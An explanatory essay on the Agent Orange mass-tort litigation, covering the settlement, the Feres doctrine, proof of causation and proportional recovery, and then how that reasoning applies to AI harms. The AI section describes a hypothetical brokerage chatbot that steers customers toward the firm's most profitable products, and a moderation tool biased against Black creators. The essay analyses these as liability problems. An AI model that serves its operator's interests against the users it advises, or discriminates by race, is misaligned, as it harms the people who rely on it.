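# The Agent Orange litigation as a precedent for liability for AI harms

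## What was the Agent Orange case, and how did it end?

*In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* was a set of about 600 lawsuits over Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in South Vietnam during the Vietnam War. American, Australian and New Zealand veterans and their families sued the chemical companies that made it, blaming it for cancers, skin disease, miscarriages and birth defects. On 7 May 1984, the day jury selection was to begin in a federal court in New York, seven companies agreed to pay $180 million without admitting liability, and no jury ever heard the case. The judge, Jack Weinstein, thought that hardly any of the veterans could have proved that the herbicide had made them ill.

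Lawyers call the case a mass tort, meaning a civil wrong, such as selling a dangerous product, that allegedly injured many people. It is relevant to AI because it raised two questions that AI may raise again: how the law should treat a harm that shows up only in statistics, and when a company that supplies the military is exempt from liability.

### The herbicide

Agent Orange was a half-and-half mixture of two weedkillers, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, and took its name from the orange stripe on its barrels. Making 2,4,5-T leaves traces of a toxic by-product, a dioxin called TCDD, and some companies' batches contained much more of it than others'.

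The military sprayed Agent Orange to clear the jungle near supply routes, power lines and bases, so that enemy forces had less cover, and to destroy enemy crops, according to the main appeals ruling, the Second Circuit's *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (1987). The spraying began in 1965 and peaked in 1969, when the military used 3.25 million gallons. In all, it sprayed about 11.2 million gallons over as much as a tenth of South Vietnam. These figures come from the law professor Peter Schuck's 1986 book *Agent Orange on Trial*, as cited in O'Neill's review of the same name.

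Monsanto, later one of the main manufacturers of Agent Orange, told the army in 1952 that 2,4,5-T contained a toxic contaminant. By 1963 the army's review of the studies pointed to some added risk of chloracne, a severe but reversible skin disorder. In 1969 a leaked report for the National Cancer Institute indicated that 2,4,5-T caused birth defects, and the government stopped using the herbicide in Vietnam the next year. These dates mattered in court because the companies argued that the government had known as much about the danger as they had.

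Many veterans first connected their illnesses with the spraying after a television report about Maude deVictor, a benefits counselor at the Veterans Administration in Chicago who thought she saw a pattern in the claims she handled. The agency accepted only chloracne as a result of herbicide exposure. It refused most of the veterans' claims, so they turned to the manufacturers.

### One veteran's suit becomes a class action

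Paul Reutershan, a veteran dying of cancer in Connecticut, read about deVictor and sued in a New York state court in July 1978. He asked for $10 million from Dow, Monsanto and Diamond Shamrock, according to Abboud's *In re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation (1979-1984)*. He died within months. Another veteran, Frank McCarthy, took up the cause and brought in Victor Yannacone, a Long Island lawyer who had helped found the Environmental Defense Fund. In January 1979 Reutershan's estate turned the suit into a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position and the result binds all who don't opt out.

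Other veterans were filing similar suits around the country. In March 1979 the two sides jointly asked the federal panel that handles overlapping suits to send them all to one court. According to Abboud, Dow's lawyer, Leonard Rivkin of Rivkin Radler, wanted this because one case would cost less to defend than thousands, and because a loss in one court could not then be used against Dow in another. The panel chose the Eastern District of New York. Judge George Pratt ran the litigation there until October 1983, when he left to take up new duties on the appeals court and Weinstein replaced him.

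Weinstein moved fast, setting the trial for the following May and formally certifying the class. It covered anyone who had served in the American, Australian or New Zealand forces between 1961 and 1972 and was injured by the herbicides in or near Vietnam, along with spouses, parents and children born before 1984. More than 100,000 people received letters about the case, and newspapers, radio and television carried notices. About 2,440 people opted out to sue separately, though about 600 of them asked to rejoin after the case settled.

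The class trial would have dealt with the companies' common defenses and with general causation, which is whether a product can cause a given kind of harm. Each veteran would have needed a separate trial on specific causation, which is whether the product caused that person's harm, and on the amount of damages. The veterans had to prove both kinds of causation by a preponderance of the evidence, the civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. This was difficult because every disease they complained of also occurs in people who were never near Vietnam, and studies of veterans had not found the diseases to be more common among them.

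On appeal, the Second Circuit reluctantly upheld the decision to let the case proceed as a class action. The judges doubted that it was useful to try general causation by itself, since nobody claimed that exposure always caused harm and the real issue was whom it had harmed. They upheld the class action because the companies' defense, that they had only supplied what the government ordered, applied to every plaintiff alike. The judges added that certifying a class would have been a mistake if civilians had sued over exposure to dioxin in civilian life.

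### Why the veterans could not sue the government

The veterans sued the government, which seemed the natural defendant because it had ordered the herbicide, chosen where to spray it and sent the soldiers there. They lost because of the Feres doctrine. This doctrine, from the 1950 Supreme Court decision *Feres v. United States*, bars members of the armed forces from recovering damages from the United States for injuries that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service."

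Van Graafeiland (1987) wrote the appeal ruling that applied the *Feres* doctrine, *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation*. The veterans' lawyers had tried to avoid the doctrine by dividing the government's alleged wrongs into failing to warn recruits before they joined, exposing them while they served, and failing to warn or treat them afterwards. The judges held that all of these claims were closely tied to military service. They also relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for negligence but makes an exception for policy decisions, such as President Kennedy's decision to use Agent Orange. Counsel called the *Feres* reasoning "balderdash", but Van Graafeiland replied that it remained the law and that his court had to follow it.

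The companies also could not recover their payments from the government, because a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *Stencel*, barred a supplier from recovering what it had paid to an injured soldier. Weeks before the trial date, Weinstein brought the government back into the case anyway, on the ground that *Feres* did not cover the wives' and children's own claims. O'Neill reports that Schuck thought Weinstein saw the government's participation as essential to a settlement, but also thought the move was unfair to a party that had done no trial preparation. The government refused to negotiate, and Weinstein eventually ruled in its favor on these claims too, which left the companies as the only possible source of damages.

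### The settlement and the money

In April 1984 Weinstein appointed three special masters, outside lawyers who help a judge with a particular task, to broker a deal. The talks ran through the last weekend before trial and ended in a settlement just before dawn on Monday. Weinstein then held eleven days of hearings in five cities on whether the settlement was fair. Almost 500 people testified, and many said that they had wanted a trial, that the sum was too small, and that the companies had admitted nothing.

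In *In re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation*, Weinstein (1984) still approved the deal, subject to later decisions on fees and distribution, mainly because he thought it "highly unlikely" that any plaintiff, except perhaps those with chloracne, could prove that Agent Orange had caused an illness. The veterans would also have needed new law to win, which meant years of appeals and probably no money. Their lawyers had already spent millions of dollars and might not be able to continue. He also worried that a defeat in court would hurt the veterans' case in Congress, which he regarded as the proper source of help. By settling, the companies avoided tens of millions of dollars in legal costs and a slight chance of owing billions.

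Weinstein's opinion is a weaker precedent than its length and fame suggest. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and he was deciding only whether to approve a settlement the parties had already reached. Much of what he wrote about liability predicted what courts might one day accept. He discussed a single award of damages for the whole class, to be shared among its members, but doubted that the legal system was ready for one outside a voluntary settlement.

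About 240,000 veterans and family members filed claims. An equal split would have given each $750, before lawyers' fees and interest. Weinstein instead set aside three quarters of the fund for veterans with long-term total disabilities and the survivors of veterans who had died. A disabled veteran could receive up to $12,000 if he showed that he had probably been exposed and that his disability did not come mainly from a physical injury such as a wound. He did not have to show that Agent Orange had caused the disability. The veterans' lawyers had proposed paying people with any of 24 listed conditions. Weinstein called that "essentially arbitrary", because the evidence gave no basis for listing one disease and leaving out another. Children with birth defects received no cash, because the evidence for their claims was even weaker. Weinstein meant them to benefit from a foundation that would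 pay for services. The appeals court rejected an independent foundation but allowed him to fund such projects under his own supervision.

The payments ended in 1997. By then, according to the Second Circuit's *Stephenson v. Dow Chemical Co* (2001), about 52,000 people had received a total of $196.5 million, an average of roughly $3,800 each, and another $71.3 million had gone to agencies that served veterans and their families. The total exceeds the $180 million settlement because the fund earned interest.

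The Second Circuit judges who heard the appeals in 1987 described the $180 million settlement as having "nuisance value", the price a defendant pays to be rid of a lawsuit it would probably win. They calculated that if a serious claim was worth $500,000, the settlement would pay for only 360 of them. The veterans who objected to the deal counted at least 20,000 such claims, which would have come to $10 billion. The settlement was at most a small multiple of what the companies would have spent on lawyers if they had kept fighting. The court concluded that the veterans' case was worth very little, not that they had been cheated, because the proof of causation was so weak and the judges were convinced that the defense for government suppliers would have defeated every claim.

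Veterans who had opted out did worse. Weinstein dismissed their suits in 1985 on two grounds: they could not prove causation, and the government contractor defense protected the companies. The appeals court affirmed on the second ground, so his ruling that the causation evidence was too weak to go to a jury never became appellate precedent. The Supreme Court denied a petition for review by 287 of these veterans, on which the US Department of Justice had filed a memorandum, *Lombardi v. Dow Chemical Company* (1987).

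The 1987 appeal decisions carry more legal weight than Weinstein's opinion because they came from an appeals court. But they bind only the federal courts of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The remark about civilian class actions was an aside, so it does not bind even those courts.

### The lawyers' side agreement

By the autumn of 1983 the veterans' case had nearly run out of money. Yannacone's group withdrew that September, citing the cost, and a committee that grew to nine lawyers replaced it. In December six of the nine each promised to advance $200,000 for expenses. In return, each would receive three times his advance from the fees the court awarded the committee, before the members divided the rest.

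The agreement would have cut the fee Weinstein set for David Dean, who was to have led the trial, from $1,424,283 to $542,310. It would have raised the fee for Newton Schwartz, who had put in money and done much less of the work, from $41,886 to $513,026. Weinstein learned of the agreement only months after the settlement. He let it stand with some reluctance, partly because the case might have collapsed without the money.

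Miner (1987), writing for the appeals court in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation*, reversed the trial judge. A lawyer who will receive three times his advance gets the same return whether the case settles now or in five years. Once an offer is big enough to cover that return, he has little reason to risk a trial, whatever his clients might gain from one. Miner held that this temptation was reason enough to reject the agreement, even if the settlement turned out to be fair. Somewhat inconsistently, the same panel left the settlement in place, reasoning that claims this weak would not have settled for more anyway.

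Yannacone judges the settlement more harshly. *The Agent Orange litigation*, on the website of his firm, Yannalaw, reproduces the aims that veterans and their families dictated in 1979. They wanted medical care, above all for their children, and cross-examination in open court to test the companies' safety claims. The settlement ruled out that cross-examination. Elsewhere on the site, Yannalaw accuses the lawyers who took over of selling out the veterans. Yannacone was the lead counsel they replaced, so his account is partisan, but the ruling on the side agreement shows that his suspicion about their incentives had some basis.

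### Veterans who fell ill after the money was gone

The settlement expressly covered people who were not yet ill, but it paid nothing for a death or disability that came after 31 December 1994. Weinstein expected almost all valid claims to appear before that cutoff. When veterans who had fallen ill after the settlement tried to sue in 1989 and 1990, the courts held them to the settlement because they could still claim from the fund.

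Some veterans learned they were ill only after the 1984 settlement. Joe Isaacson, who had worked at a base for aircraft that did the spraying, learned in 1996 that he had non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Daniel Stephenson, a former helicopter pilot, learned in 1998 that he had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Both sued, and Weinstein dismissed their cases because the settlement had already resolved all such claims.

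In 2001 the Second Circuit reversed him. A settlement can bind absent class members only if someone adequately represented them, and the court found that no one had adequately represented Stephenson and Isaacson. It relied on two Supreme Court decisions about asbestos, *Amchem* (1997) and *Ortiz* (1999). People who are already sick want generous payments immediately, while people who have only been exposed need a fund that will last. The same representatives had negotiated for both groups, and the fund ran out of money before Stephenson and Isaacson knew they were ill. The companies argued that there was no conflict because everyone's claim was equally hopeless. The court replied that the strength of a claim doesn't affect whether the person bringing it was adequately represented.

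On 9 June 2003, the US Supreme Court (2003) affirmed the judgment for the Stephensons "by an equally divided Court", with Justice Stevens not taking part. It vacated the judgment for the Isaacsons and sent their case back for reconsideration in light of *Syngenta v. Henson*, a recent decision on when defendants may move a suit from state to federal court. A tie leaves the lower court's judgment in place but sets no national precedent, so the 2001 ruling remains law in the Second Circuit. The tie also left open whether a class settlement can extinguish the claims of people who are not yet ill.

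Defendants dislike the ruling because, as Aiosa and Majkowski (2010) argue in *Thirty Years of Agent Orange Litigation*, a company that cannot bind future claimants can never be sure that a settlement has ended the litigation. Aiosa and Majkowski are partners at Rivkin Radler, which defended Dow, but Weinstein made the same complaint and wrote that the decision "helped cripple class actions". The veterans gained little from the ruling. Fourteen other sets of plaintiffs joined the Stephensons and Isaacsons, and all of them lost because the courts again found that the government supplier defense protected the companies. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2009.

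## Why could the veterans not prove causation, and what did the judge propose?

To win an ordinary product liability case, a plaintiff must show that a product injured him and that the defendant made it. The veterans could show neither. Nobody could tell which company's herbicide had reached a given soldier (the indeterminate defendant problem), or which of the sick veterans would have stayed healthy without exposure (the indeterminate plaintiff problem). In his 1984 opinion on the settlement, Weinstein thought courts could resolve the first problem by extending existing law, but that the second required a remedy no court had tried in a case like this.

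### Which company made the herbicide?

Seven companies made over 99% of the Agent Orange used in Vietnam. According to Weinstein, each drum carried a contract number that identified its maker, though the Second Circuit judges described the barrels as unlabeled. The veterans could not use the number to trace their exposure to a company, because crews in Vietnam emptied the drums into large tanks, where the products mixed, and there were no adequate records of who was exposed to which batch. The mixing mattered because some companies' herbicide may have averaged less than one part per million of dioxin and another's more than ten, so perhaps only some of the companies had sold anything harmful.

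Courts had relaxed the rules for plaintiffs in this position before. Enterprise liability treats the companies in an industry as a group if they jointly controlled a risk. It comes from *Hall v. Du Pont*, a 1972 case that Weinstein had decided, about children hurt by blasting caps, which were destroyed when they exploded. The children's lawyers alleged that the makers had tracked such accidents through their trade association and had jointly rejected warning labels. The veterans argued that the herbicide makers had likewise all failed to remove enough dioxin. Weinstein disagreed because the companies had behaved differently, except perhaps in their silence toward the government. Dow and Hercules seem to have cut their dioxin below the level anyone could then detect, while Monsanto's and Diamond Shamrock's levels stayed much higher.

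Alternative liability comes from *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, one of them hit him, and he could not tell which. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his, and a hunter who could not prove it was liable for the whole injury. The judges thought it fairer to put the burden of proof on the careless hunters than on the innocent man one of them had shot.

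That reasoning works less well when there are many possible culprits. DES was a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women, some of whose daughters later developed vaginal cancer. About 200 companies had made it, in largely identical form. Only five were defendants in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, so possibly none of them had made the pills that the plaintiff's mother took. In 1980 the California Supreme Court adopted market-share liability. If a plaintiff sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each would pay the fraction of her damages that matched its share of sales, unless it showed that it had not made her mother's pills. A company with a tenth of the market would pay a tenth of each judgment, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm its own pills did.

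*Write This Down* (Page, 2019) explains that state courts split over market-share liability. New York's highest court went furthest in 1989, when it made companies pay their share even if they plainly had not supplied the DES that the plaintiff's mother took. The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa refused to make a company pay for harm it might not have caused. Several courts that accepted market-share liability suggested that it might apply only to DES.

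Weinstein thought Agent Orange was a better case for dividing liability than DES, because nearly every maker was in court and good production records survived. But the products were not equally toxic, so sales alone would have been a poor measure of each company's share of the harm. He thought a company that made 20% of a product but probably caused 60% of the harm should pay 60% of the damages.

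The rule he designed for the trial turned on a duty to warn. Normally a company need not warn anyone about a competitor's product. The veterans had a good argument for an exception, since all seven makers sold to one customer and knew that it would mix their products. Dow had called a meeting in March 1965 at which it told several other makers that it had found relatively high dioxin levels in competitors' herbicides. A Hercules memo from that July recorded fears of a congressional investigation and restrictive laws. Even a company with a clean product stood to lose sales if anyone spoke up. On the other hand, it seemed harsh to make a company pay for its silence about a danger it may not have been sure of. Weinstein's compromise was to shift the burden of proof. A veteran would have had to show that, more likely than not:

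1. he was injured;
2. Agent Orange caused the injury;
3. the company knew or should have known that Agent Orange, whether its own or another maker's, was dangerous as used in Vietnam, and failed to warn the government; and
4. the company had sold the government Agent Orange that might have reached him.

The company could then avoid liability by proving that its product could not have caused the injury, for instance because it contained no harmful amount of dioxin. Otherwise it was jointly liable with the other makers that had failed to clear themselves, unless it could show that it should pay only part, for instance because it had supplied a small share of the total or its product was purer. It could also use the defense for government suppliers by proving that the government knew as much about the dangers as the company did, or would have gone ahead even with that knowledge.

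Weinstein called this a rule "unique to this case", and he never had to apply it at trial because the case settled. Under the rule, a veteran would still have had to prove that Agent Orange, whoever made it, had caused his illness.

### Which veterans did it harm?

The best evidence on that point was epidemiology, which compares how often a disease occurs in people exposed to something and in similar people who were not. Suppose that X cases would have occurred in a group anyway and that exposure adds Y more. If nothing distinguishes one case from another, the chance that exposure caused any particular case is

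Y / (X + Y)

The preponderance rule requires a chance above one half, and the fraction is above one half only when Y is greater than X. A plaintiff who relies only on statistics therefore cannot win unless exposure more than doubles the number of cases.

If X is 100 and Y is 20, the chance that the product caused any one patient's illness is 20/120, or about 17%. That is below 50%, so all 120 patients lose, including the 20 whom the product made ill, and the company pays nothing. If Y is 101 instead, the chance for each of the 201 patients is just over 50%, so all of them collect in full and the company pays for 100 cases it did not cause.

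Proportional recovery bases total damages on the number of extra cases and divides the money among everyone who is ill. The table compares the two rules, using Weinstein's figure of $1 million in damages per case.

| Expected cases (X) | Extra cases (Y) | Chance for each patient | All-or-nothing: total paid | Proportional: total paid | Proportional: paid to each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
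| 100 | 20 | 17% | $0 | $20 million | about $167,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | $0 | $100 million | $500,000 |
| 100 | 101 | 50.2% | $201 million | $101 million | about $502,000 |

Real studies give a range rather than a single number, which makes the cutoff harder to defend. Weinstein imagined evidence that a product had raised the incidence of a disease by somewhere between 80% and 120%. Two juries could read that evidence almost the same way and reach opposite verdicts. The formula also counts only extra cases, a weakness he did not discuss. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland pointed out in 1999 that exposure may also bring forward illnesses that people would have developed later. In that case, the true chance of causation is higher than Y/(X+Y).

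A plaintiff with a signature disease, meaning one with only one known cause, avoids the problem. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, comes from asbestos, so X is close to zero and the fraction is close to one, however few cases there are. The daughters of women who took DES were in much the same position, because they knew the drug had harmed them and only needed to identify its maker. But asbestos also causes lung cancer, as does smoking, so not all asbestos victims have a signature disease. Chloracne was the closest thing to a signature disease for dioxin, and very few veterans had it.

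Some courts required evidence about the individual plaintiff, such as a doctor's findings, in addition to a statistical probability of causation above 50%. The law professor Louis Jaffe had argued in 1951 that a 55% chance was not enough by itself, because a jury that relied on it would only be guessing.

### Paying for the total harm

David Rosenberg, a law professor at Harvard, attacked both requirements in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, a 1984 article on which Weinstein drew heavily. Rosenberg argued that evidence about an individual is no less probabilistic than a population study. He wanted companies to pay in proportion to the probability that their product had caused the disease, whether that probability was above or below one half. He argued partly from deterrence, because a company that pays nothing unless its product doubles a risk has little reason to reduce smaller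 risks. He also thought that assessing each victim's damages separately would use up much of the money, so he favored trying the claims together and paying victims according to a schedule.

Weinstein's version relied on a class action, in which one trial would establish the total harm. In his example, ten companies make a product that reaches 10 million people, and 1,100 of them develop cancer where 1,000 would be expected to. There is a 9% chance that the product caused any one patient's cancer, so each patient would lose an individual suit. Weinstein would have awarded the class $100 million, or about $90,000 per patient.

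A court would first have to be satisfied that the extra cases were not due to chance. The judge's rough test was two standard deviations, or about 63 extra cases when 1,000 are expected. Fifty extra cases might therefore lead to no liability, while 100 would make the companies liable for all 100. This brings back a cutoff, though usually a much lower one. When 100 cases are expected (X = 100), the cutoff is 20 extra cases, which is where the patients in the first row of the table would be.

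Weinstein considered making the companies disprove causation for each patient, as a federal judge in Utah had recently required of the government in *Allen v. United States*, a case about fallout from nuclear tests. He thought this would go too far, because the companies in his example would have to pay for 1,000 cancers that none of them had caused, since neither they nor the patients could identify those cases. The two hunters, by contrast, had to answer for a single wound that one of them had certainly inflicted. An appeals court reversed *Allen* in 1987, though on the ground of government immunity.

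One objection to proportional recovery is that it pays people the product never harmed, who make up 100 of the 120 in the small example. But the all-or-nothing rule also pays such people whenever Y exceeds X. Weinstein replied that a company has no valid complaint if it pays no more than the total harm it caused.

This does little for the 20 patients the product harmed, who receive only a sixth of their losses. Weinstein answered that they would otherwise receive nothing. That is true when Y is no greater than X. When Y is greater, proportional recovery gives victims less than the full compensation they would have won under the ordinary rule.

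The proposal also departs from the idea that a lawsuit decides whether this defendant injured this plaintiff. Rosenberg's point about evidence only partly answers this objection. If all evidence is probabilistic, courts have no good reason to demand individual evidence on top of statistics, but they can still insist on a probability above one half. A better reply is that in these cases a court can measure the harm to the group with some confidence but can hardly measure the harm to any one member. Weinstein found support for this in job discrimination cases. When more workers had suffered discrimination than there were promotions available, nobody could say who would have been promoted, so some courts calculated the total lost pay and divided it among the workers.

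The judge knew of no court that had used the method in a mass exposure case, except perhaps in a settlement, and his own appeals court had rejected a similar method for consumer overcharges in 1973. He would have preferred legislation, and he conceded that making it easier to sue might help lawyers extract settlements for weak claims.

Weinstein was right to doubt that courts were ready, as American courts have generally not adopted proportional recovery for people who are already ill from a toxic exposure. Some instead formally require evidence that the exposure doubled the risk. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit did so in 1995 in the *Daubert* case, about a drug for morning sickness, and the Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Havner* (1997). In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a job discrimination suit, the US Supreme Court disapproved of what it called "Trial by Formula",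 which weakened the analogy that Weinstein had found most useful. Courts have been more receptive to proportional damages in medical malpractice, where many states let a patient recover for a lost chance of a cure even when that chance was below one half.

### The 1985 dismissal

Proportional recovery still requires a value for Y, and the veterans could not show that it was above zero. Weinstein gave this as his main reason for dismissing the claims of 281 veterans who had left the class. In *Memorandum, Order and Judgment in Re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation*, Weinstein (1985) relied on studies of the veterans themselves. The Air Force had studied nearly all the men who flew the spraying missions, using 1,024 matched pairs, and found insufficient evidence that herbicides had harmed their health. Australian researchers followed 46,166 men and found no significantly higher death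 rate among those who had served in Vietnam, except among army engineers. The researchers offered other explanations for that exception. Studies in both countries found no general increase in birth defects among veterans' children.

The veterans answered with affidavits from two doctors, Barry Singer and Samuel Epstein. Singer blamed Agent Orange "absent any evidence" of other causes, but he had not ruled them out. Epstein claimed to rule them out, but he relied on standard forms the veterans had filled in. Weinstein excluded both men's opinions as unreliable. He contrasted the case with a 1984 decision about a farm worker who died after long exposure to the weedkiller paraquat. The worker's side had won without population studies because the specialists who treated him testified that paraquat had killed him.

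The veterans who had opted out of the class action also could not rely on a class-wide award. Weinstein held that there was "no possible theory of law" on which they could recover. He also cited their inability to name the maker as a reason to rule against them, but did not mention the burden-shifting rule he had worked out eight months earlier. On appeal, Winter (1987), in *In Re "agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation Mdl No. 381*, noted that the trial court had rejected such theories without saying so. The appeals court upheld the causation ruling only against 28 veterans who had submitted no evidence.

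In *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability* (1985), Judge Weinstein of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York dealt separately with the case of John Lilley, an Air Force cargo inspector who died of lymphoma in 1976. Weinstein assumed that the companies had breached a duty to Lilley and that Lilley had been in contact with Agent Orange, which left only causation to decide. Lilley's expert relied on studies of animals and industrial workers and did not discuss the studies of veterans that had found no link. Weinstein dismissed the claim and wrote that if a link emerged later, the government should deal with compensation.

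The ruling was sound on the evidence the judge had, but that evidence was weaker than the word "negative" suggests. Many cancers take decades to appear, and the Air Force researchers themselves recommended following the men for 20 years. Some of the studies also compared everyone who had served in Vietnam with people who had not, which mixed heavily exposed men with those who were hardly exposed. About 600,000 of the 2.6 million who served were reportedly exposed. If exposure had raised their risk of a disease by half, the rate for the whole 2.6 million would have risen by only about 12%, which is easy to miss when the disease is rare.

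### Later science and the Agent Orange Act

In 1987 Winter summed up the studies of the herbicide's effect on American and allied troops: "Nothing harmful so far as can be told." Later research superseded that view. In 1994 a National Academy of Sciences committee found sufficient evidence of an association between the herbicides and several diseases, including soft-tissue sarcoma, non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and Hodgkin's disease. Much of its evidence came from studies of chemical and farm workers. Weinstein had set aside studies of this kind because the workers' exposure differed from the veterans'. In 1997 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified TCDD as a human carcinogen.

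This would probably have helped some veterans prove general causation, but not specific causation. The committee could not estimate the added risk to veterans because nobody had good records of their exposure, so Y remained unknown. Abboud overstates the evidence, especially for the children, when he writes that scientists confirmed that Agent Orange caused cancers in veterans and developmental problems in their children. The academy rated the evidence on spina bifida, a defect of the spine, as only "limited or suggestive" in 1996 and later downgraded it.

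Congress at first did very little. A 1984 law covered only chloracne and porphyria cutanea tarda, a rare liver disorder. By May of that year, according to Winter, the Veterans Administration had granted 13 claims for chloracne and two for the liver disorder, but it later decided that none of the 13 cases was chloracne.

The Agent Orange Act of 1991 removed the need for individual proof of causation. The government now presumes that anyone who served in Vietnam during the war was exposed, and that the exposure caused any disease they have that is on an official list, unless there is affirmative evidence to the contrary. The act also required the government to have the academy review the science regularly, and to add a disease to the list when the credible evidence for an association at least equaled the evidence against it. This test is much easier to meet than the preponderance rule, because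 Y only has to be as likely as not to be above zero, however small it is compared with X.

The benefits are not proportional either, because every eligible veteran with a listed disease qualifies for the normal disability payments, including those who would have been ill anyway. The list has grown to include type 2 diabetes, heart disease and high blood pressure, which are so common in older men that exposure probably caused only a small share of the cases. A court could hardly make a company pay on that basis, but taxpayers fund these benefits and nobody has to be at fault. Non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, the cancer that killed John Lilley and that Joe Isaacson developed, was on the list from the start. The government added multiple myeloma, Daniel Stephenson's disease, in 1994.

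## Does the reasoning about causation carry over to widespread AI harms?

The reasoning carries over best to biased or self-interested decisions that an AI system makes about thousands of people, and worst to the deaths and injuries over which families are now suing AI companies. Scholars of AI liability seem to borrow the doctrines but rarely cite the Agent Orange case. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested in 2026 that courts or legislatures apply proportional recovery to AI, but he takes the idea from Rosenberg's article and does not mention the veterans. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses DES and asbestos as examples of courts relaxing the proof of causation. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) bases its proposal on *Sindell*, the DES case. This is unsurprising, since Weinstein's proposals never became law.

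### The self-dealing chatbot

Wilf-Townsend writes about "probabilistic wrongs", in which people can prove that an AI tool harmed some members of a group but not which ones. This is the indeterminate plaintiff problem. In his main example, a brokerage firm sells investments through a chatbot, and the law requires the firm to put its customers' interests first. The chatbot recommends the firm's most profitable products to 5,000 customers. Market surveys and expert testimony show that an unbiased chatbot would have recommended them to only 4,000. The firm has therefore wrongly steered 1,000 customers toward those products, but no one can tell which customers they were.

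In the notation used for the veterans, X is 4,000 and Y is 1,000, so the chance that the bias affected any one customer is 20%. Under the preponderance rule, all 5,000 lose. If each wrongly steered customer lost $10,000, the firm would pay $10 million under proportional recovery, and each of the 5,000 would get $2,000, or 20% of one person's damages. Wilf-Townsend concedes that nobody would receive full compensation and that 4,000 people would receive money they arguably don't deserve. But the firm would pay $50 million for $10 million of harm if everyone were compensated in full, and nothing under the preponderance rule.

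Another of his examples matches the first row of the earlier table. A video platform's moderation tool rejects Black creators' videos about 20% more often than similar videos by other people, so each Black creator whose video it rejects has a 17% chance of being a victim of the bias.

Plaintiffs in such cases have a large advantage over the veterans, who could not show that Y was above zero. A company can count its system's decisions, and an expert can test the system on invented customers who differ in only one respect. The harm also appears at once instead of decades later. But the testing is expensive, and companies may fight hard to keep their algorithms secret. Wilf-Townsend points out that a good claim for $100,000 is not worth bringing if it costs $200,000 to litigate. Plaintiffs also need some evidence before they can reach that stage. He loosely modeled the video example on *Newman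 v. Google*, which a federal judge in California dismissed after giving the plaintiffs six chances to state a proper claim. The judge thought it plausible that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race, but found that the plaintiffs had not alleged nearly enough to suggest it had discriminated against them.

### Can an expert rerun the model?

An expert can sometimes show that an AI model caused a harm by running the customer's data through a different model and seeing what changes. No comparable test could show whether a particular veteran would have become ill without exposure to dioxin. Wilf-Townsend gives the hypothetical example of a negligently designed tool for cancer screening. If a well-designed tool detects a cancer that the first tool missed in the same data, the patient has good evidence that the bad design led to the missed diagnosis.

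This works because the patient either had cancer or did not. There may be no correct answer for a rejected video. Several models can be equally fair and accurate overall and still give different results for the same video, so the result depends on which model the expert picks. Wilf-Townsend calls this "model multiplicity". Chatbots also have "model inconsistency", because they generate their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. New York City's chatbot for businesses once told a reporter from The Markup, a news site, that landlords had to accept housing vouchers. When ten of the site's staff asked the same question, all of them got the opposite answer.

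Randomness alone may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, because an expert can run the same customer through both chatbots many times. Suppose the firm's chatbot recommends the profitable product to one customer in 60 runs out of 100, and an unbiased chatbot does so in 10. The chance that the bias caused her recommendation is then roughly 50/60, or 83%, and she could win under the ordinary rule. For another customer the figures might be 55 and 50, making the chance only 9%. The 20% in the original example is an average, and the chances for individual customers may vary widely.

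Repeated runs do not solve the problem of multiplicity, since the two sides would still argue over which model counts as unbiased. They work badly for long conversations, because the customer would have replied differently to different advice. They are also possible only if the company kept the old model.

### Bringing the claims together

Few of the customers would sue individually for $2,000, and a court can award damages for the total harm only if the case covers the whole group. AI makes class actions easier when one algorithm makes decisions that many people used to make separately. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the workers' class failed partly because many managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion. If a single algorithm had made those decisions, the workers could have challenged the algorithm. Tenants have brought a suit of this kind over RealPage's software, which recommends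 rents to landlords. The defendants answer that the software only makes recommendations and that each landlord decides for itself.

Personalization makes class actions harder. If a chatbot tells every customer something different, a court may have to read each conversation to find out whom it misled. The 1987 Agent Orange appeal is a bad precedent for plaintiffs here. That class action survived only because of the shared defense for government suppliers, which a company that sells a chatbot to the public usually won't have.

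Wilf-Townsend writes that lawmakers can reduce the problem by moving liability up the supply chain, toward the company that developed the model, because its choices in training affected everyone alike. Colorado's 2024 AI law did this by requiring developers to take reasonable care against discrimination by their systems, though only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

Lawmakers can also make companies liable for merely using a banned tool, so that nobody has to prove what the tool decided. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant says that an AI-scored video interview was a lie detector test, which Massachusetts employers may not require. If he is right, applicants who took the test could each claim $500 without showing that it was why they weren't hired. This rule is simple to apply, but unlike proportional recovery, it might make a company with a slightly biased system owe as much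 as one with a very biased system.

Courts have mostly refused to adopt proportional recovery themselves, so Wilf-Townsend sees new AI statutes as the opportunity to introduce it. He is probably right that a statute is needed. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court softened its hostility to "Trial by Formula" and let a class rely on a statistical sample. But it allowed this only where each member could have relied on the same sample in a separate suit, and a brokerage customer with a 20% chance would lose such a suit.

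### Which company's model did it?

People who use a chatbot normally know who made it, so the indeterminate defendant problem should be rarer than it was with Agent Orange. Lior proposes market-share liability for the exceptions, particularly harms that take years to appear, such as mistakes in AI-assisted gene editing. She argues that a few large companies dominate the industry, that their models are similar, and that they learn from one another's experience. She also expects the rule to encourage companies to track where their products go.

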